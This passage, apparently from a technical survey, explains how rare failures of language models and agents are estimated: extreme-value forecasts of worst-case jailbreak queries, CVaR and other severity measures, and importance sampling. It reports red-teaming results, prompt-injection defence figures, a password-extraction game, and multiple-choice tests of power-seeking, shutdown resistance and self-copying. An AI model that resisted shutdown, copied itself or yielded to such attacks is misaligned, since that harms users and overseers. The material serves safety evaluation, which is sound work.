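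The ranking of two attacks can also change with N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text of a prompt did worse than ADV-LLM, a more elaborate attack, on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts from data on 100 attempts per request. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. (Another passage of their paper puts it at 1.25.)

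The beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the formula predicts that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed on all of them. That prediction would be wrong for a system like A, where nearly every input is completely safe. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values may change with the chosen set of requests.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the elicitation probability, even when nobody intends an attack. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings overstates the effect of a typical one, but a low elicitation probability for one wording is still weak evidence about other wordings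 of the same request.

### Forecasting the worst input

An evaluator can measure elicitation probabilities for perhaps 1,000 inputs, while the deployment may have 100,000 or many more. The largest probability in the bigger set will usually be higher, because there are more chances to draw a dangerous input. Jones and colleagues forecast it from the smaller set in five steps:

1. Estimate p(x) for each of the m evaluation inputs.
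2. Convert each probability into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores and give each a survival probability, which is the estimated share of inputs with a higher score. For the i-th highest score this is about i/m, so the top score among 1,000 inputs represents about one input in 1,000.
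4. Fit a straight line, log(survival probability) = aψ + b, to those ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to a survival probability of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs in the deployment. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). (The formula for ψ in their paper has the sign of b reversed.)

In an invented example with 1,000 evaluation inputs, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the highest is 1 in 100. If the points for the ten highest probabilities lie exactly on a line, its slope a is −3.32 and its intercept b is −11.98.

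| Share of inputs at least this risky | Elicitation score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 0.55 | 56% | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs halves the logarithm of the worst probability, so that probability might rise from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² and then to 10⁻¹. Jones and colleagues describe this as a power law.

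A test that ran each of the 1,000 inputs once would have about a 98% chance of finding no failures. But on the same curve, running 100,000 inputs once each would produce about five failures. The forecast can predict these failures because it uses differences between inputs, which a count of zero failures leaves out.

The same line gives the other two measures. For the behaviour frequency, the evaluator finds the share of inputs at which the line reaches τ. In the example, the line reaches 50% at about 1 input in 550,000. For the aggregate risk, the evaluator draws n random elicitation probabilities, using the measured values for most inputs and the line for the rarest ones, and puts them into the formula.

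### Why a straight line

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent values from one distribution. Under fairly general conditions, and after rescaling, the distribution of this maximum approaches one of three forms. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of exceeding ψ is

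1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/s)),

where μ sets the location and s the spread. When ψ is large, this is very close to exp(−(ψ − μ)/s). The logarithm of that expression is −(ψ − μ)/s, which is a straight line in ψ.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three forms elicitation scores follow. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel form with an analogy to training, where a language model's error on new text falls along a power law as developers use more computing power. Sampling more queries and keeping the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation, so its results might improve in a similar way. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but evidence that it works has to come from the accuracy of its forecasts.

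Even when the maximum score has the Gumbel form, the logarithm of the survival probability may not follow a straight line over the range an evaluator needs. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that normally distributed scores have maxima of the Gumbel type, but their log survival probability is curved. A straight-line forecast of the worst case is too high for these scores, and too low if the tail is heavier than the line assumes.

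### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological hazards. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safeguards write 100,000 queries about each of the 19. Most of the tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling replies.

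The tests of worst-query risk used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their base versions. The tests of aggregate risk simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries. The tests of behaviour frequency used the probability of a key word within the harmful sentence, with thresholds from 10% to 90%. They included cases where queries above the threshold were so rare that none would be expected in the evaluation.

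They compared the results with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores and so relies mostly on typical queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Measure | Extreme value forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 4,500) |
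| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 330) |

The extreme value forecast underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of tests, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was a factor of 50, but the errors were very uneven. Overall, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Larger evaluation sets helped. With about 900 evaluation queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. With only 100 evaluation queries and a deployment of 10,000, the extreme value forecast was slightly worse than the baseline.

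The probability of one exact sentence is also a poor measure of the risk, as Angell and colleagues point out, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues partly addressed this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and looked for a key word anywhere in the reply. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation would stay the highest gave an average error of 0.47 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3. When the worst query's probability crossed 50% only in the larger set, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

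Jones and colleagues also tested for power-seeking, resistance to being shut down, and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and measured how likely the model was to choose the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. Their method's average error in predicting worst-query risk was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well at predicting averages and other summaries over sets of ten questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not predict what an agent does, so the results are stronger evidence for the extrapolation than for any claim about misaligned agents.

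Angell and colleagues tested a related prediction without fitting a line. If F is the behaviour frequency above τ (the fraction of inputs that exceed τ), the chance that at least one of n independent inputs exceeds τ is 1 − (1 − F)^n. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used it to predict the worst case in the remaining 70%, and the predictions agreed closely with the results. The test was fairly easy because the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both.

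### What the ten highest scores can miss

The forecast extends a line fitted to ten points, so one unusual input can tilt the line and change its predictions far beyond those points. Jones and colleagues found that averaging behaviour-frequency forecasts over many random evaluation sets halved the error, which suggests that much of the error came from which inputs happened to be sampled. A developer with only one evaluation set can't reduce the error this way.

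Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into parts with different causes. Leaving aside a remainder that is small for some tails but not all, the forecast score minus the actual worst score is

rank term + curvature term − missing-kind term.

The rank term is the noise from having only a few top scores. With ten points and the usual way of assigning survival probabilities, it makes the forecast too high on average, which fits Jones and colleagues underestimating the worst query only 34% of the time. The curvature term is the error from fitting a straight line to a curved tail, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The missing-kind term, which Schwarzer and Niekum call the occupancy term, always lowers the forecast. It arises when a rare, dangerous kind of input appears in the deployment but not in the evaluation.

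Using more points reduces the noise. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the error for a perfectly straight tail and a deployment about eight times the size of the evaluation. Fitting 50 points instead of 10 cut the expected squared error by a factor of about 4.6. But the extra points come from less extreme inputs, so the line may fit the ordinary inputs better and the dangerous ones worse. A larger evaluation set avoids this trade-off.

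Using more points doesn't help when the evaluation is missing a kind of input. Suppose 1 task in 10,000 involves a shared folder, and such tasks are far more dangerous than the rest. An evaluation of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. If the evaluation includes none, the line describes only tasks without shared folders. In the extreme case of System A, there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 inputs in an evaluation would have elicitation probabilities of exactly zero, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

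Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Some lakes turn abruptly colder below a certain depth, which suggests how the method can fail.

Schwarzer and Niekum found large errors of this kind with real prompts. They took WildChat conversations marked as toxic and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues were mostly too high, but the inputs were very different. In the earlier misuse tests, each forecast used queries on a single question, all generated from the same instructions. Real prompts cover many subjects and styles, so a small sample is more likely to miss a dangerous kind of prompt.

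### Changed usage and adaptive users

The forecast also assumes that the evaluation and the deployment have the same distribution of inputs. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, but Schwarzer and Niekum did, using a game where users try to extract a password from a model. When the evaluation contained only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A company therefore can't show that its forecast is reliable merely by showing that its test tasks resemble its customers' tasks on average.

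A tail probability depends on both the model and the set of inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies to prompts assembled from random tokens. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They present the results as a common reference for comparing models and caution against reading them as rates in deployment.

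A more capable model can attract new uses. Attackers also adjust their prompts after refusals, and once one finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt. Their worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among n independent attempts, and a skilled attacker may reach the same probability in far fewer.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using the inputs that customers send. A developer could then update the forecasts as usage changes and see the worst probability rising before it becomes high. This would help with gradual changes but give little warning of a new attack that works the first time someone tries it.

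Forecasts for real deployments may also have to extrapolate much further than the tests did. For worst-query risk, the tests covered deployments less than 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to carry over, since this is only a little further on a logarithmic plot. But the additional queries may include kinds of input that are absent even from a set of 100,000.

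### Training a model so that its tail is predictable

If the forecast fails because of the shape of the tail of a model's risk scores, a developer can try to change the model. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large mock deployment. They forecast the worst scores in the second set from the first, then train the model to reduce the squared forecast error. This training could make a model more predictable by making it uniformly dangerous, so their main method blocks the part of each training signal that would raise an input's risk score. In a trial without this block, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

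They tested the method on the password game, using a small language model, and on a navigation task in which a simulated agent had to avoid traps. In both, they made a dangerous kind of input so rare that the evaluation set usually contained none. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on passwords or layouts not used in training. Calibration here means adjusting the forecasts with a formula fitted to past errors.

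| Method | Password game | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Training for predictability | 60 | 14 |
| The same, plus calibration | 75 | 52 |
| Training to reduce risk directly | below 6 | 15 |
| The same, plus calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |

These factors apply to squared errors, so a factor of 60 means a typical error became about eight times smaller. In the navigation task, ordinary training to avoid the traps improved the forecast just as much until the researchers added calibration.

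The gain in the password game may come at least partly from a narrower spread of scores. Training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 powers of ten, and bringing all the scores closer together reduces forecast errors even if the tail is no straighter. In a harder version of the game, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. After Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the narrower spread, the factor was 0.20, so the forecast had become worse by that measure. They offer the adjustment as a diagnostic and note that other adjustments would give other values. An algorithm had also optimised the most dangerous prompts against the original model, so the fall in leak probability doesn't show how well the retrained model would withstand prompts optimised against it.

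A gentler version of the training limits how far the scores can move and how much they can bunch together. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, and hardly changed the models' behaviour on ordinary prompts. After the adjustment for spread, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2. This is better evidence that training can straighten a tail, although the training only about halves a typical error. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts.

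Any score used in training can become a worse measure of the risk it stands for. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it did so only after the first token. The retrained model leaked it in none. In their first attempts on the WildChat prompts, however, the models stopped giving normal replies.

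The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters. The method also needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs during training, so a developer still has to run the large test. They expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs repeated forecasts from small new sets of inputs.

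## Measuring how severe the failures are

Suppose two companies each run an agent on 10 million tasks, and each agent makes ten unauthorised deletions, each affecting a different customer. The first company's ten affected customers all restore their data from backups within an afternoon. Nine of the second company's do the same, but the tenth, a clinic, permanently loses its patient records. Both agents have a failure rate of one in a million, because every failure above the cut-off counts equally.

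To include severity, an evaluator can give each trial a loss, L. The loss is zero when nothing goes wrong and otherwise equals the amount of harm in some unit, such as euros or lost records.

### Four summaries of the same losses

In a hypothetical example, system A loses 100 units in one in 1,000 trials, and system B loses 100,000 units in one in a million trials. Neither loses anything in its other trials.

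The expected loss is the average loss per trial, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. It is 0.1 units for both systems.

Value at risk at level q is the q-quantile of the losses, which is the smallest loss x for which P(L ≤ x) is at least q. At the 99.95% level, it is 100 for A, which has a loss in 0.1% of trials, and zero for B. It would still be zero for B if B's rare loss were a billion units, because value at risk does not depend on the size of losses beyond the quantile.

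Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning, gives the definition as an integral over quantiles. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) writes it as

CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

If the cutoff for the worst fraction of runs falls inside a group of equal losses, the average includes only enough of that group to fill the fraction. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system that scores 0 in 4% of runs, 0.5 in 8% and 1 in the rest. The worst 10% of runs consists of all the runs that score 0 and three-quarters of those that score 0.5, so the average score is 0.3.

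An exceedance curve plots P(L > x), the probability of a loss above x, for every x. A's curve stays at 1 in 1,000 up to a loss of 100 and then drops to zero. B's stays at 1 in 1,000,000 up to a loss of 100,000 and then drops to zero. The area under each curve is the expected loss, which is 0.1 for both, but the curves show that A is more likely to cause a loss above 50 and that only B can cause a loss above 5,000. Multiplying the curve by the exposure gives the expected number of losses above each size.

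| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value at risk, 99.95% | 100 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the worst 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average of the worst one in a million | 100 | 100,000 |

### How deep a tail measure has to reach

The two systems have the same average for the worst 1% and the worst 0.1% because those fractions include every failure of either system. When the failure probability is no greater than the tail fraction α, CVaR is the expected loss divided by α. Bourigault and colleagues prove a version of this for the multi-step systems they study, where CVaR moves exactly with the mean when failures are rarer than α.

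If an agent deletes data once in a million tasks and otherwise causes no loss, the average loss over its worst 5% of tasks is 20 times its expected loss. This average therefore ranks such agents in the same order as expected loss does. It shows the full size of a loss only if the fraction of tasks it covers is no larger than the probability of that loss.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses a common shortcut, defining CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. This works for scores that vary continuously, but not for systems A and B. Their 99.9% value at risk is zero, so the average includes every trial and gives 0.1 instead of 100.

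Measuring severity far into the tail also takes a lot of data. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* runs each system 100 times and averages the ten worst runs, which gives the average for the worst 10%. Getting ten runs from the worst one in a million would take about 10 million trials. The company's test of 300,000 tasks would be expected to contain only 0.3 such runs.

Calculating losses over a longer unit of exposure can make rare losses show up in an ordinary tail measure. If A and B each run a million independent tasks a month, both have an expected monthly loss of 100,000 units. In the worst 5% of months, A loses about 107,000 units on average and B about 347,000. The evaluator still needs the failure rates to calculate these figures, but the company can compare them with its reserves.

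### When a few losses dominate the average

A's and B's losses each have one fixed size, but real losses vary, and the largest may be far bigger than any in the test. A loss distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows. In a power law, the probability of a loss above x is proportional to x^(−1/ξ), where a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if ξ is below 1. When ξ is exactly 1, each tenfold range of loss sizes adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the sum is infinite. A sample from a distribution with an infinite mean still has a finite average, but that average jumps with each new record loss and never settles. If ξ is between ½ and 1, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the usual standard error is not a reliable estimate of the error in the average.

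For some language-model outputs, the tail of the severity distribution gets heavier further out. Eshra and colleagues measured severity as the length of a reply, since very long replies waste computing power. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on high reasoning effort and prompts built from random tokens, about 1 reply in 10 reached 878 tokens, 1 in 100 reached 1,719, 1 in 1,000 reached 8,118, and 1 in 3,000 reached 20,000. Roughly doubling the length from 878 to 1,719 tokens made a reply ten times rarer, but more than doubling it from 8,118 to 20,000 made it only three times rarer.

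The best-known study of heavy tails in catastrophes is *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean 4.9 million. If the mean were finite, the largest epidemic's share of all deaths should shrink towards zero as the record grows, but Cirillo and Taleb found that it does not. They estimated ξ at 1.62, which means that an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. The estimate comes from about 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, and its standard error is 0.52, so ξ could be below 1.

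Cirillo and Taleb recommend planning for extreme epidemics, as Dutch engineers planned for extreme seas when they used the distribution of maximum sea levels to set the height of dykes. They conclude that policymakers should not base precautions on an epidemic model's average forecast, or compare average deaths from epidemics with those from car accidents or falls from ladders. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, add that standard results can fail or even reverse when the mean is infinite, and urge great caution whenever an evaluator can't rule out an infinite mean.

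Even with a good estimate of the failure rate, the expected loss can remain very uncertain. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to critics of Taleb's work, points out that the error in a probability can be small while the error in the quantity at stake is infinite. An evaluator might know the deletion rate to within 10% and still have little idea of the expected loss, because the next deletion could cause a larger loss than all the previous ones combined.

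Navaie applies the argument to AI and treats its risks as fat-tailed. The evidence from epidemics doesn't establish this, because epidemics have heavy tails at least partly because each infection can cause more, and many AI failures don't spread this way. Deleting one customer's folder, for example, doesn't cause another customer's folder to be deleted. A faulty update that reaches every customer at once, or an agent that spreads malicious code, could behave much more like an epidemic. Evaluators should therefore check whether each type of failure can set off others.

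### Limits on the size of a loss

No real loss is infinite. An epidemic, for example, cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true mean death toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb build this limit into their calculation. They stretch the death tolls mathematically so that the world's population corresponds to infinity, fit a power law to the stretched values, and convert the result back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the resulting mean is 20.1 million, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. With smaller epidemics included, the mean is 7 million, compared with a recorded 4.9 million.

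Cirillo and Taleb had found much the same for war in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 and estimated that the true mean number of casualties was at least 1.5 times the recorded mean. The limit on casualties makes the mean finite, but the sample mean can still be much too low.

An upper limit on losses constrains the expected loss less when the limit is high. Suppose the probability of a loss above x is 1/√x for every x above 1. If no loss can exceed a million units, the expected loss is about 2,000. If the limit is a billion, it is about 63,000. A sample with no losses near either limit would be hardly any help in telling the two cases apart.

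Some limits reduce what a company has to pay without reducing the customer's loss. *Agnostic insurability of model classes* (2012) mentions that insurers commonly cap payments, even when the customer's loss exceeds the cap. Similarly, the agent's company could cap its liability by contract at €1 million per customer, but the clinic would still lose all its records. A permission system that blocks the agent from deleting more than 50 records per task would limit the customer's loss, as long as the agent can't bypass it or repeat the task.

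### Why severity levels are not amounts

Many harms have no natural unit, so evaluators rate their severity in levels. These levels are ordinal, so they show that level 4 is worse than level 3, but not by how much. Suppose two versions of the clerical agent each make 20 unauthorised deletions in 10 million tasks, and the first version's deletions are all at level 3 while the second's are all at level 4. The second version's failures are more severe, but evaluators can't tell from the levels whether they are twice as harmful or ten times as harmful.

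| Severity level | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: restored within an hour | 10 | 16 |
| 2: restored within a day | 8 | 0 |
| 3: some records lost permanently | 2 | 0 |
| 4: all records lost permanently | 0 | 4 |

Both versions have an average level of 1.6. If the levels had the values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead, version 2 would score almost 14 times as badly as version 1. With the values 1, 5, 6 and 7, version 1 would score worse. All three sets of values keep the levels in the same order, so the order alone can't justify any of these results.

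*MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for mental-health conversations, converts five severity levels into a score by subtracting the level from 5 and dividing by 4. Every step is therefore worth 0.25, whether it separates two mild failures or the two worst levels. Its attack success rate instead counts all results at level 2 or above equally.

Multiplying likelihood levels by severity levels is no safer, because the product can rank a failure above one with a larger expected loss. Suppose severity level s stands for a loss of €10^s, and likelihood levels 1 and 2 stand for probabilities of one in a million and one in 100,000. A failure with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5 and has an expected loss of €0.10. A failure with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6 but has an expected loss of only €0.01.

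*Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives its grader rules for combining severity and likelihood instead of multiplying them. For example, a severity of 6 or more on its seven-point scale is enough for a poor overall score, however unlikely the harm. Such rules stop a low likelihood from cancelling out a severe harm, although someone still has to choose the thresholds.

Counting failures at each severity level doesn't require assigning numerical values to the levels. An evaluator can report four total losses of records in 10 million tasks for version 2 and none for version 1, each with its own upper confidence bound. Adding the counts from the most severe level down gives the number of failures at or above each level, which is an exceedance curve for ordinal data. If one version has fewer failures at or above every level, it is better under any values that increase with severity. Here, version 1 has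 more failures at level 2 or above (10 against 4) but fewer at level 3 or above (2 against 4). Choosing between them requires a judgment about how many day-long outages are as bad as one permanent loss.

### Tail measures for language models and agents

Abhishek and colleagues used CVaR as their main statistic for 11 language models. Each model answered 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three other language models graded the replies for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined the grades into a harm score between 0 and 1 and converted it to a logarithmic scale with no upper limit. Each model's CVaR was its average score on its worst 5% of prompts, about 45 prompts.

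| Model | Mean score | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

One paper argues that the mean hides large differences in the tail, but its own results give this only modest support. Ranking all 11 models by the tail average instead of the mean swaps just one pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The highest tail average is five times the lowest, compared with nearly 14 times for the mean.

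The choice of scale also affects the ranking. On the logarithmic scale, Qwen3 has a slightly worse tail than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the original scale from 0 to 1, Gemini's is slightly worse, at 0.971 against 0.967. The difference may be noise, but the reversal shows that CVaR, as an average, has the same trouble with ordinal scores as other averages. Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as ordinal and not calibrated to real harm.

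*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a tail measure to control an agent. Its method gives the agent a fixed risk budget for a whole task. Before each step, it samples several possible outcomes, assigns each a loss, and computes an average of the worst ones that gives more weight to higher losses. It then compares this average with the remaining budget. With Llama 3 70B, attacks that planted malicious instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 43.5% of the time, down from 87.75% without a defence. For instructions hidden in material the agent retrieved, success fell from 45.5% to 13.95%. The defence did not reduce the agent's performance when there was no attack. These results show large improvements on common failures but provide little evidence about rare ones, because a handful of sampled outcomes will almost never include a one-in-a-million loss.

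Training methods that use CVaR have the same limitation. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains GPT-2 and GPT-J to improve their worst outputs, on the grounds that constraining the average lets good outputs offset toxic ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the tail fraction adjustable, but its examples range from 20% to 80%. A model could improve greatly on the worst fifth of its outputs without any change in the worst one in a million.

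Bourigault and colleagues propose a more efficient way to estimate CVaR when an evaluator can test the steps of a workflow separately. The evaluator runs a small pilot to estimate which steps contribute most to the uncertainty in the tail average, then uses most of the remaining queries on those steps. In reviews of financial questions that took six model calls each, the squared error was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than with complete runs at the same cost. But a pilot can miss a rare, severe outcome, and the method's theoretical guarantee doesn't hold uniformly as failures become rarer.

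Yu and colleagues weight failures by severity in a benchmark on teenagers' mental health. They took four severity levels from a clinical assessment and used expert judgment to weight them 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. For each model, they estimated the burden of each scenario by multiplying its weight by the shortfall in the quality of the reply and by the estimated number of such conversations a month. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated burden was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5.

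That ratio mostly reflects how many teenagers use each product. Both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the calculation uses a 59% share of users for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. GPT-5.6 Sol's burden per conversation was lower, at about 0.34 compared with 0.52 for the Claude model. A public-health agency might want the total burden, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

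### Where the severity figures come from

Few of these severity figures come from observed harm. In Yu and colleagues' review, most of the benchmarks that graded severity used grades that came from their authors' judgment or a model's labels, or that had no stated basis. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls its severity ratings illustrative. The criteria for these ratings include how easily someone could detect the failure before it did harm, which is partly a matter of likelihood. Multiplying such a rating by a failure rate would count some of the likelihood twice.

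Agreement between graders is limited evidence that severity scores are accurate. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, averages two language models' ratings of each hazard on a scale from 1 to 10. The models ranked the hazards very similarly (correlation 0.94), and people agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 comparisons. These results support the order of the hazards but not the distances between them, so a hazard rated 8 could be twice or a thousand times as bad as one rated 4. In the teenage mental-health benchmark, the automated grader matched an expert on 77% of 30 replies, and the weights and user numbers add further uncertainty.

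Even when severity is measured in money, which has a meaningful unit, the choice of average can change the result by a factor of ten. Yu and colleagues estimated copyright liability at about $14,000 a year, using damages of $31,591 per case. The $31,591 figure is a mean on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to a typical case than to the arithmetic mean needed to calculate an expected loss. They put a severe case, two standard deviations higher, at about $2.9 million. If damages follow a log-normal distribution with that spread, the arithmetic mean is about $400,000 per case, and the expected liability is roughly $175,000 a year.

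## Estimating rates too small to count directly

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million by counting failures takes about 100 million trials for a standard error of a tenth of the rate. A rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 10 million. Few evaluators can run a language model that many times, let alone an agent that takes 20 actions per task. Several methods can estimate such rates from far fewer trials, but each makes an assumption that counting doesn't.

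Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, credit Wu and Hilton with formalising the problem of estimating rare events in language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton asked how often a random input would make a model choose one particular next token. More recent work estimates the probability of whole harmful replies.

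### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are commoner, then reweights the results to recover the true rate. For a fixed input to a language model, the samples can come from a copy of the model that someone has altered to fail more often. The evaluator then takes four steps:

1. Sample k replies to the input from the altered model.
2. Grade each reply x, setting h(x) to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
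3. Give each failure a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model writes exactly that reply and q(x) is the same probability for the altered model.
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by k.

The estimate is therefore

(1/k) × [w(x₁)h(x₁) + w(x₂)h(x₂) + … + w(x_k)h(x_k)].

In an invented example, the clerical agent can delete a customer's data in only two ways. It can empty an archive folder that holds live records, or it can delete the records directly. Each way is a single fixed sequence of tokens. The evaluator runs the altered agent 1,000 times.

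| Outcome | Probability, original agent | Probability, altered agent | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empties the archive | 0.9 in a million | 30% | 3 in a million | 300 |
| Deletes directly | 0.1 in a million | 10% | 1 in a million | 100 |
| No deletion | nearly 100% | 60% | not needed | 600 |

The weights of the 400 failures add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million. The standard error is about 4% of the rate. Plain sampling would need more than 500 million runs to be as precise.

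The method requires that the altered model can produce every failure the original can. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose a different altered agent deletes directly in 40% of runs but empties the archive in only 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of including no emptied archive, in which case the estimate is about 0.1 in a million, ten times too low. If one such run does appear, its weight is 0.009 and the estimate is about 9 in a million.

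Long outputs make uneven weights more likely, because the weight of a reply is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the altered model does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the formula to conversations by multiplying the ratios across turns, with a simulated user writing the user's messages. They did not test this extension, and an agent's task can run to many thousands of tokens.

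### Rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for their 313 StrongREJECT requests. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from plain sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain an average of 0.05 failures. They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. The advantage over plain sampling was larger for flattery, which was the rarer fault.

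The evaluator has to decide how strongly to alter the model. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but it also makes the weights more uneven because the altered model is further from the original. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose a setting, then applied it to all of them.

The check compared the results with 10,000 plain samples per request and excluded requests for which those samples contained no failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the plain estimate is based on about one failure. The check therefore supports the method at rates of 1 in 1,000 but gives little information about its accuracy below 1 in 10,000.

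This matters for their experiment with Grok-3's rewordings. The table gives more of the estimated elicitation probabilities.

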